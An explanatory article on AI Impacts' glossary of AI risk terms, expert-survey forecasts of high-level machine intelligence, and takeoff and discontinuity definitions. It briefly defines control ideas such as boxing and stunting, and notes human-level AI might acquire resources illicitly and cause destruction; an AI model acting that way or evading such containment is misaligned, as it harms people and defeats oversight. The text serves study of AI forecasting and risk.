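# AI Impacts' glossary of AI forecasting and risk terms

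## What the glossary contains and where its definitions come from

AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* is an online list of short definitions for people who read or write about the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts published it on 30 October 2015. Its 71 entries run from "AI timeline" to "word embedding" and cover forecasting, the control of powerful AI systems, ethics, strategy and a little machine learning.

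AI Impacts is a small nonprofit research group that Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts*. Grace was then a part-time researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, and Christiano often worked with it. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) quotes the two ideas behind the project. The first is that the details of AI's arrival matter, since having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy. The second is that existing data and reasoning can improve guesses about those details.

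Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, is still lead researcher. Stewart and Grace (2022) reported in *December 2022 updates and fundraising* that the team had grown from two to seven full-time members in a year. AI Impacts now lists Grace as its only researcher, with two people in support, which leaves few people to maintain reference pages that the group meant to revise continuously.

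In early 2023 the group moved its research pages to a wiki. AI Impacts (2023) explained that the pages had always been "updatable reference pages organized by topic", and that the new format would make this clearer. AI Impacts' *Sitemap* now lists the glossary among the wiki's featured articles, but there is no sign that anyone has added entries to it. One copy of AI Impacts' wiki page gives the last change as 21 September 2022 at 07:37, the same date and minute as the group's pages on human-level AI and hardware overhang, which is what a bulk import would produce. A later copy from AI Impacts attributes the last change to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, and visitors can view the page's source but cannot edit it. The text could still have changed during the import. The counts and quotations below come from the version on the group's original site.

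### The entries by kind

Most entries give a term and a one- or two-sentence definition, often with a page reference. A few add an example. "Step risk", for instance, is a risk that comes from making a transition and does not simply grow with the time the transition takes. The entry's example is crossing a minefield, which is no safer when done faster.

The forecasting entries concern when advanced AI will arrive and what has to be in place first. AI Impacts defines an AI timeline as an expectation about "how much time will lapse before important AI events", especially the arrival of human-level AI or a similar milestone. The term can also mean the actual length of time until those events. "Timelines have shortened" may therefore mean that forecasters now expect the events sooner or that development has sped up, and either can happen without the other. The definition also leaves the end point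 open, so a timeline is not very informative unless its author names the milestone.

Two further entries divide human-level AI into hardware and software. Human-level hardware "matches the information-processing ability of the human brain", and human-level software "matches the algorithmic efficiency of the human brain" at the tasks the brain does. The division is useful for forecasting from data, because researchers can try to estimate the brain's processing power and compare it with the price of chips before anyone knows how to write the software. The software half is much harder to quantify, because measuring the efficiency of the brain's algorithms would require knowing a good deal about them.

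Superintelligence, in the glossary, is an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Three phrases in that definition call for judgment: "greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest". Two careful people could look at the same machine, agree on every test score and still disagree about whether it qualifies. AI Impacts also lists three varieties:

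- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

The first two varieties exceed a human mind, which stays roughly fixed, but the third exceeds whatever is "current", so its threshold rises as AI systems improve.

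A large group of entries covers ways of keeping an AI under control. Capability control methods avoid bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do. Boxing means building the AI's surroundings "so as to minimize interaction between the AI and the outside world", and stunting means limiting its abilities, for instance by restricting its access to information. A different approach is anthropic capture, in which the AI suspects it is inside a simulation and so behaves in ways its simulators would reward. Related entries sort AI systems by how much they do unprompted. An oracle "only answers questions", a genie carries out one high-level command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly pursuing long-range objectives.

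Other entries concern what the AI would want to do rather than what it would be able to do. The value loading problem is "the problem of causing the AI to pursue human values". Under direct specification, programmers work out what humans value and write it into the system. Under indirect normativity, they specify a way of specifying those values. Under value learning, the AI acquires the values itself, and AI Impacts lists several methods for this, including a reinforcement learning approach that rewards the AI "for behaviors that more closely approximate human values". Augmentation avoids designing good motives from scratch by starting with a creature that already has them, such as a human, and making it smarter.

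Only three entries are plain machine-learning terms: backpropagation, feature and word embedding. Backpropagation is "a fast method of computing the derivative of cost" with respect to a network's parameters, which makes it possible to train the network by gradient descent. A word embedding maps words to vectors so that similar relationships between words correspond to similar differences between vectors. The illustration contains a mistake. Writing E(x) for the vector of the word x, AI Impacts gives

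E(king) − E(queen) ≈ E(woman) − E(man).

The left side points from female to male, but the right side points from male to female. The right side should be E(man) − E(woman). The error is harmless to readers who know the subject, but it could confuse the newcomers a glossary is meant to help.

### The debt to Bostrom

Thirty-one of the 71 entries cite *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another entry, on existential risk, cites a 2002 work of his. Six entries consist entirely of direct quotations from Bostrom. The notes name only one other author, Michael Nielsen, whose online textbook is the reference for backpropagation.

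Nearly every entry on control and values has a citation. The entries for AI timeline, human-level AI, human-level hardware, human-level software, takeoff and hardware overhang have none, so for these AI Impacts offers its own wording without a source. "Recalcitrance", "mind crime" and "perverse instantiation" also come from Bostrom's book, though their entries have no citation, so the count of 31 understates how much the glossary draws on it.

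The glossary omits or changes part of the meaning of some terms from Bostrom's book. In Bostrom's formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the "optimization power" applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance". AI Impacts defines optimization power as the strength of a process's ability to improve systems and recalcitrance as "how difficult a system is to improve", but it puts them in separate entries and leaves out the formula that relates them. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority to dominate the world, while the glossary defines it as enough to control most of the resources of the universe, which is much harder to achieve.

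This dependence gives the vocabulary a coherence that a list by many authors would lack, and the page numbers direct readers to the arguments. It also brings in one picture of advanced AI. Most of the entries on control and values concern "the AI", a single agent with goals, whose programmers must restrain it or instill the right values. Alternatives appear mainly as contrasts. A tool AI is defined as "not 'like an agent'", and a multipolar outcome as one in which no single agent controls most of the resources. The glossary has no entry for the view, associated with the engineer Eric Drexler, that advanced AI might take the form of many narrow services working together. It also lacks an entry for "alignment", now the usual name for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

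The format also makes contested claims look settled. The entry for the orthogonality thesis begins "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal", and the entry for the instrumental convergence thesis states just as flatly that some subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals and that "we can identify" them. Bostrom argued for both positions, and others dispute them. AI Impacts marks some ideas, such as the intelligence explosion, as hypothetical, but in these two entries only the word "thesis" suggests that the claim is open to dispute.

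### Where the four main terms stand

The glossary has no entries for two terms central to AI Impacts' own research, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and discontinuity. *Human-Level AI* (2014) defines HLMI, the milestone in the group's surveys of AI researchers. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines discontinuity, the group's word for abrupt progress far above the past trend. The glossary does have entries for takeoff, the emergence of a superintelligence, and hardware overhang, a surplus of computing hardware that AI could take over. *Hardware overhang* (2018) later covered the second term at greater length.

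| Term | Entry in the glossary | Main definition | First published | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | No | *Human-Level AI* | 23 January 2014 | 7 August 2022 |
| Takeoff | Yes | The glossary | 30 October 2015 | None known |
| Discontinuity | No | *Discontinuous progress investigation* | 2 February 2015 | 12 April 2020 |
| Hardware overhang | Yes | *Hardware overhang* | 16 July 2018 | 17 July 2018 |

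The page on human-level AI first appeared in 2014, but its definition of HLMI comes from surveys of 2016 and 2022, so that passage must have been added later. The discontinuity page on the original site was last substantially updated on 12 April 2020, while the wiki copy from AI Impacts (2015) is dated 8 March 2021.

### Two other ways of fixing a vocabulary

AI Impacts wrote one definition per term, for readers. Lagerros and Goldhaber (2019) wrote the definitions in *Dictionary* so that people who forecast AI can later agree on who was right. They developed it with users of the forecasting platform Metaculus. A definition only has to pick out a natural category clearly enough to settle a question, and their company, Parallel, says it is not searching for the "one true definition" of a term.

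Release 0.3.0 of Parallel's *Dictionary* lists 24 terms. It defines a job as automatable once a machine can do it better than an employee of median skill, "with 6 months of training or less", for no more than 10,000 times that employee's cost. It gives ambulance driver and epidemiologist as examples of jobs that were not automatable as of 2019. Parallel's *Guidelines* ask forecasters to tag a prediction with the release they used and to put a caret after any word they use in a different sense. AI Impacts' glossary has no such conventions, so someone who cites it cannot specify which version they mean.

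This precision has drawbacks. Even the definition of "automatable" leaves it unclear whether the six months of training are the machine's or the employee's. A "job" is an occupation on a list kept by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so data scientist did not count as a job in 2019 because the list had no category for it. The numbers in the definitions are also adjustable, and Parallel's *Open Problems* acknowledges that different choices "can capture very different things". The most serious drawback is limited coverage. Parallel advises forecasters against using eleven terms, which it put on a separate list. They include artificial general intelligence, human-level AI, alignment, overhang and "discontinuous scaling", and much of what AI Impacts studies is on that list. Forecasters who follow the advice get questions with clear answers, but these may no longer be the questions people cared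 about.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, is closer to a record of how terms are used. It covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, in four groups: terms for the forms such systems might take, the paths developers might follow to build them, their effects on society, and particular dangerous capabilities. The review distinguishes three purposes for a definition (building AI, studying its effects and regulating it) and notes that a term may suit one purpose but not another. It shows disagreements that are hidden when AI Impacts gives a single definition for a term. The review deliberately doesn't recommend one definition over another, so someone who needs one for a survey or a forecast still has to choose.

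Its strongest argument is about the effects of word choice in law. Courts often read statutory terms by their ordinary meaning, which may not be what specialists had in mind, and a definition that was a good proxy for the danger when legislators wrote it can become a poor one. In the 1990s, American export controls set a numerical threshold for a "high-performance computer". Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. Parallel's definitions could become outdated in the same way because they use fixed percentages and cost multiples. Numbered releases make a dictionary easier to update than a statute.

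## High-level machine intelligence and human-level AI

AI Impacts defines human-level AI as AI that "matches human capabilities in virtually every domain of interest", and warns that people use the term ambiguously. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "skill at performing intellectual tasks" over a range at least as varied as a human's, in contrast to "narrow" AI, which is good only at particular tasks. It says AGI is synonymous with human-level AI for some meanings of the latter.

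The two terms can also differ in meaning. The definition of AGI requires breadth but doesn't specify how well a system must do each task. It also covers only intellectual tasks, whereas "every domain of interest" may or may not include physical work such as plumbing. Neither entry mentions cost.

### What "human-level" leaves open

According to AI Impacts (2014), people use "human-level" to describe either an AI that reproduces what a human does at any cost and speed, or one that is cheap enough to replace a human. A system that did one person's job for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level at any cost but not at human cost. Human-level AI at any cost matters for how people will react to it and for whether it might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. Human-level AI at human cost matters for jobs and economic growth, because those effects depend on many people choosing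 the machine over a worker.

AI Impacts found it hard to say how long the gap between human-level AI and high-level machine intelligence would last. Few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short gap. But an early human-level system might be several orders of magnitude more expensive, or much slower.

Quality raises similar problems. If machines replaced every hairdresser but gave slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price, would they be human-level? If a few customers insisted on human waiters, would a machine that could do everything else fail to qualify? AI Impacts thought such a standard would be stricter than what people usually have in mind, but did not propose a better one.

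Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, also argued that the term "human-level AI" is misleading, because it suggests an even match with humans but describes a machine that most people would call extremely superhuman. A machine matches humans at every skill only once its weakest skill has caught up, and by then its other skills may be far ahead. For example, a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic.

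A looser definition would call a machine human-level when it is competitive with a person, with some skills above the human standard and some below. AI Impacts considered this too hard to define usefully. If the test were what companies pay, a microscope might count as superhuman, because some machines already cost more than a worker. AI Impacts acknowledged that, under the stricter definition, the effects people expect from human-level AI may begin before any machine technically qualifies.

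### The survey definition, clause by clause

AI Impacts needed a more exact definition for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, says that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore any aspect of a task "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

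"Unaided" rules out teams of humans and machines. If a doctor still has to check every scan, the machine has not done the task alone. Because "machines" is plural, a large collection of specialised systems could qualify. On its page about the 2023 survey, AI Impacts shortens the definition to "AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. This version sounds more like a single system and omits the jury exception and the instruction about feasibility.

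"Every task" is the most demanding part of the definition, because a single task that machines cannot do is enough to delay HLMI. Physical work counts as much as desk work. The jury exception probably covers waiters whom customers prefer because they are human. Its implications for nursing and the priesthood are less clear, since being human may be part of the service.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do work "better and more cheaply" than people. This excludes a machine that gives cheap but inferior haircuts, as well as one that can do a worker's job but costs ten billion dollars. HLMI is therefore stricter than human-level AI at human cost, since machines must beat people on both quality and price. The wording doesn't specify whether they must beat the typical worker or the best one.

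HLMI is defined by "feasibility, not adoption", so it could arrive while most people still had jobs. Laws, habits and slow investment might keep humans at work for years after machines could replace them. For its questions about individual tasks, AI Impacts defined "feasible" more precisely, to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could implement the task in less than a year if it chose to.

### The ESPAI forecasts

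For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team kept the invitation vague, paid respondents and sent many reminders to keep people with strong views about AI risk from dominating the sample. The 2023 survey was the largest of AI researchers at the time. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues have since surveyed more than 4,000 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), though AI Impacts puts their response rate at only 4%.

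A random subset of 1,714 respondents forecast HLMI, assuming that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A smaller group of 774 answered a similar question about the full automation of labor (FAOL).

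| Milestone | 50% chance, 2016 survey | 50% chance, 2022 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey | 10% chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2027 |
| FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2037 |

The HLMI forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years over the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on four more venues than the 2022 survey, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

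The form of the question affected the forecast more than the year's events did. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected HLMI with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years when the probabilities were fixed, and within 34 when the years were fixed. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so it depends heavily on the choice of question. That choice does not explain the shift since 2022, because AI Impacts used both forms in each survey.

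### Why full automation came out 69 years later

The survey counts an occupation as fully automatable once machines, without human help, can do it better than people and for less money. Full automation of labor (FAOL) occurs when all occupations are fully automatable, or when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" at higher quality and lower cost than people. The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility apply here too.

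The two milestones should nearly coincide. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task that makes up every occupation. HLMI should therefore bring FAOL with it, and FAOL might even come slightly earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation. For any year *t*, a consistent forecaster should hold that

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

The survey produced the opposite result by a wide margin, and the gap exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well.

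Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents also had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that respondents might have associated physical work with occupations but not with tasks, or might have taken FAOL to require actual adoption despite the instruction.

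The missing assumption could explain the gap only if many respondents expected a disaster that would hold AI back for decades. The difficulty of automating physical work is a more natural explanation, but it doesn't fit well with the occupations respondents expected to be automated last. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Question order seems more promising, since someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well become more cautious about all jobs. Respondents may also have thought of a "task" as small and well specified, and of an "occupation" as including judgment and responsibility. If so, they were forecasting two different events, and their answers need not conflict.

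The 2116 date is also fragile because it relies on extrapolation. Respondents who received fixed years gave no probabilities beyond 50 years ahead, and their median answer for FAOL at that point was 10%. The later part of their forecast comes from a fitted gamma curve. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which used the same method, points out that a gamma curve assumes the probability eventually reaches 100%, even though some respondents may believe the event will never happen.

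Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and combined the answers with equal weight. The combined forecast gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He worried that two separate results let readers pick the one that suits them. He checked 20 articles that cited the preprint, and seven reported a date for either milestone, six for HLMI alone and one for both. The HLMI date is still widely cited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, begins its account of expert surveys with that date, 2047, though it also discusses framing effects.

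One could object that if respondents understood the two questions differently, an average of their answers does not forecast either event. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which also differ greatly. He had only moderate confidence in merging the two milestones, and very low confidence in another change that affected the dates, taking the median of individual forecasts instead of the mean. His figures make the disagreement among respondents easier to see, with the middle half giving automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%.

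### Rival definitions

The name HLMI is older than the ESPAI. Müller and Bostrom coined it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, which drew 170 responses. They wanted a term based on behaviour that would avoid the associations of "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence". Their definition requires only that a machine can do the work of "most" human professions and match or beat a "typical" person at it. They later wrote that they should perhaps have made clear whether "most" meant most professions by number or the professions in which most people work.

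Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 about "human-level machine intelligence", which they defined by a threshold of 90% of economically relevant tasks. They also recontacted people who had taken the 2016 ESPAI and gave them AI Impacts' original wording, so the abbreviation HLMI has two definitions in their paper.

The most recent definition comes from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, judged against 2025 performance, and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. A footnote on the same page instead describes the milestone as outperforming "the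 top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

One example of how far these definitions differ is a system that beats top professionals at all desk work, costs four times as much as they do, and does no physical work.

| Definition | What machines must do | Cost limit | 50% forecast | Does the example qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, AI Impacts' glossary | Intellectual tasks across the human range | None | None | Yes |
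| Human-level AI, AI Impacts' glossary | Match humans in "virtually every domain of interest" | None stated | None | Only if physical skills are not of interest |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | None | 2040 (2012–13 survey) | Depends on "most" |
| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues | "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" of economic relevance, "better than the median human paid to do that task" | None | 2060 (2019 survey) | Probably not |
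| HLMI, ESPAI | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than humans | 2047 (2023 survey) | No |
| FAOL, ESPAI | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than humans | 2116 (2023 survey) | No |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | 2050, if before 2100 (2026 survey) | Yes, once it is on sale |

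The example fails the ESPAI definition of HLMI on both price and physical work, so adding a capable robot body would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues' definition ignores price, but the example would still fail it because physical tasks surely make up more than a tenth of economically relevant work. Whether it meets Müller and Bostrom's definition depends on how professions are counted, since desk jobs might be most of the professions on a list without being the jobs that most people do. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could declare that AGI had arrived while HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, was still far off. The dates of 2047 and 2050 refer to very different machines, so the forecasts agree less than they appear to.

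The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who gave these answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, probably in the late 2050s.

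Respondents may pay less attention to definitions than these comparisons suggest. Zhang and colleagues' milestone is much easier to reach than AI Impacts' HLMI, yet their 2019 respondents put it at 2060, while the 2016 ESPAI respondents put HLMI at 2058 when analysed in the same way. The samples differed, so this is weak evidence. Among the 49 people who answered AI Impacts' question in both years, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change. The form of the question again had a strong effect in the 2019 survey, where asking about fixed probabilities produced timelines 57% shorter than asking about fixed years. Some respondents may have been giving a general impression of when AI will rival humans, whatever the exact wording.

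### The 2023 forecasts in late 2026

The October 2023 forecasts record what researchers believed before three years of rapid progress, and AI Impacts has not replaced them. On 31 October 2025 it described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published them since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result concerns what researchers want, so it does not update the forecast for HLMI.

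Several of the 2023 forecasts for desk work now look far too slow. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, and of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, counts programming, mathematics, research and coherent work over long periods among the abilities frontier AI already has. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

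Newer forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The evaluation group METR had put the best result at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

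All of these advances are in work that a computer can do without a body. HLMI also requires machines that can perform surgery and install the wiring in a new house, which the 2023 respondents put 17 years away. AI could therefore take over most AI research well before it meets AI Impacts' definition of HLMI.

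## Takeoff and discontinuity

AI Impacts defines takeoff as "the event of the emergence of a superintelligence, often characterized by its speed". A slow takeoff takes "decades or centuries", a moderate one "months or years" and a fast one "minutes to days". A takeoff of several weeks falls between fast and moderate and has no label. The definition also has an end point but no starting point, so someone who measures takeoff from when AI can do most AI research will get a longer takeoff than someone who measures it from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even if they agree on every date.

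The glossary gives no source for the three speeds, but AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) credits them to Bostrom. That paper also describes takeoff differently, as AI going from "a small source of influence in the world" to an overwhelming one. An AI could be superintelligent without having much influence, for example if its makers kept it inside one laboratory. AI Impacts concedes that the criteria for takeoff are "generally ambiguous".

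### A two-year transition under three definitions

LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, has a reference page that divides takeoffs into soft and hard. The page also supplies the missing starting point, a threshold of capability that people often take to be human level. Paul Christiano, co-founder of AI Impacts, defined a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy, which avoids judgments about intelligence. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

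| Definition | Categories | A transition of two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' glossary | Slow: decades or centuries. Moderate: months or years. Fast: minutes to days | Moderate |
| LessWrong | Soft: years or decades. Hard: minutes, days or months | Soft |
| Christiano | Slow: a four-year doubling of output comes before the first one-year doubling | Depends on output |

A transition of six months would be moderate in the glossary and hard on LessWrong, so the two scales disagree about more than names.

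Under Christiano's definition, two transitions of the same length can count as different kinds of takeoff. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% a year until AI reaches human level, and superintelligence follows two years later. The takeoff is slow if output doubles over the four years ending with superintelligence and the first one-year doubling comes later. This requires output to grow by about 89% during the transition, or 37% a year. The takeoff is fast if companies adopt the new systems so slowly that output hardly changes until superintelligence arrives, and then doubles within a year. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, makes this point about AI that improves gradually but has little economic effect until it is nearly able to transform the economy.

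Statisticians already measure world output, so AI Impacts could test Christiano's definition against history. It looked for times when output doubled without having earlier doubled within a period four times as long, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. Anything faster than a slow takeoff would therefore be very rare but not unprecedented. The evidence is thin because it consists of rough estimates of prehistoric output, and according to a May 2020 note on the page, the spreadsheet behind the result is "temporarily wrong".

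Takeoff can also be timed by the share of human jobs that AI can do. The economist Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but dangerously steep. People had called such forecasts "slow takeoff", which Davidson considers a misnomer.

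### The intelligence explosion

AI Impacts defines an intelligence explosion as a hypothetical event in which an AI "rapidly improves" from a relatively modest level to a superhuman one, usually by repeatedly improving itself. A takeoff, by contrast, can be slow and have any cause.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave each respondent one of three questions on the subject. One was about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technology, including AI itself, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The word "could" makes these answers hard to interpret, because someone might accept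 that such a speed-up is possible without expecting it.

The other two questions were about what would happen after HLMI. The table shows the median answers from 298 respondents to the first question and 282 to the second.

| Event | Within two years of HLMI | Within thirty years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological improvement speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

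The median answers had hardly changed since 2016. Grace and colleagues report the same medians for both earlier surveys, except that the 60% was 50% in 2016. Individual answers varied widely, however. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the middle half of respondents in 2016 gave answers from 5% to 50% for a technological speed-up within two years, and from 1% to 25% for vastly better machines.

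In the glossary's terms, the typical respondent thought that a fast or moderate takeoff, lasting up to two years, was unlikely, and that superintelligence within a few decades was more likely than not. The comparison is loose because, under the survey question, machines counted as vastly better if they were "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that matched the best professionals and cost almost nothing would qualify without being a superintelligence.

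A bigger problem is that the survey question's two years start at HLMI. AI could take over AI research well before then, so an intelligence explosion could be well under way, or over, before the two years begin. Recent forecasts start from the automation of research instead. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report from Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision as of August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

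In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. After that estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The forecasters define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose its automated ones. Before METR's estimate, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of 2028.

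*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them divided over when an intelligence explosion might happen and whether one is possible. It defines an explosion as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. This definition is not quite consistent, because if each generation arrived sooner than the last and brought a larger improvement, growth would be faster than exponential. Exponential growth alone would not distinguish an explosion from the progress of recent years.

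### How AI Impacts measures a discontinuity

Arguments about fast takeoff often assume that AI will make a sudden leap. AI Impacts investigated how often other technologies had done so. It defines a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation", and measures it by how many years early the progress came. A moderate discontinuity is a single advance equal to 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and a large one is equal to at least 100 years. A discontinuity of either size is robust if a researcher judges it a clear break from the past trend. This excludes cases where the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to extrapolate with confidence.

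For a trend that grows by a fixed amount *r* each year, the size of a discontinuity is

(*x*₁ − *x*₀) / *r* − *t*,

where *x*₀ is the previous record, *x*₁ is the new one and *t* is the number of years between them. In AI Impacts' own example, the last record was 600 units, the trend was 2 units a year, and five years later a new development reached 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Five of those years had actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The example also exposes a small inconsistency. A hundred years of progress occurred on one occasion, which fits the definition of a large discontinuity, but the calculated size of 95 years makes it moderate.

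For a trend that doubles every *T* years, the corresponding formula is

*T* × log₂(*x*₁ / *x*₀) − *t*.

Subtracting the elapsed time means that catching up to the trend doesn't count as a discontinuity. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once, the discontinuity is zero.

The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on which trend is chosen, so two careful researchers could get different results from the same records. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers treated progress as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and did not usually look for a better-fitting curve. They reconsidered the trend at each new data point. After one jump they kept the old trend, but after two in a row they generally accepted that a faster period had begun and judged the third point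 against the new rate.

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of subjects to study from friends, readers, social media, a public bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, then favoured those that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. It left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street after her household found the cheapest supplier. The sample is useful for learning what discontinuities look like, but it exaggerates how common they are.

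### What the case studies found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, spread over 20 of the trends. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Ten events produced those 14, because one event can break several records at once.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2600 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
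| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
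| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

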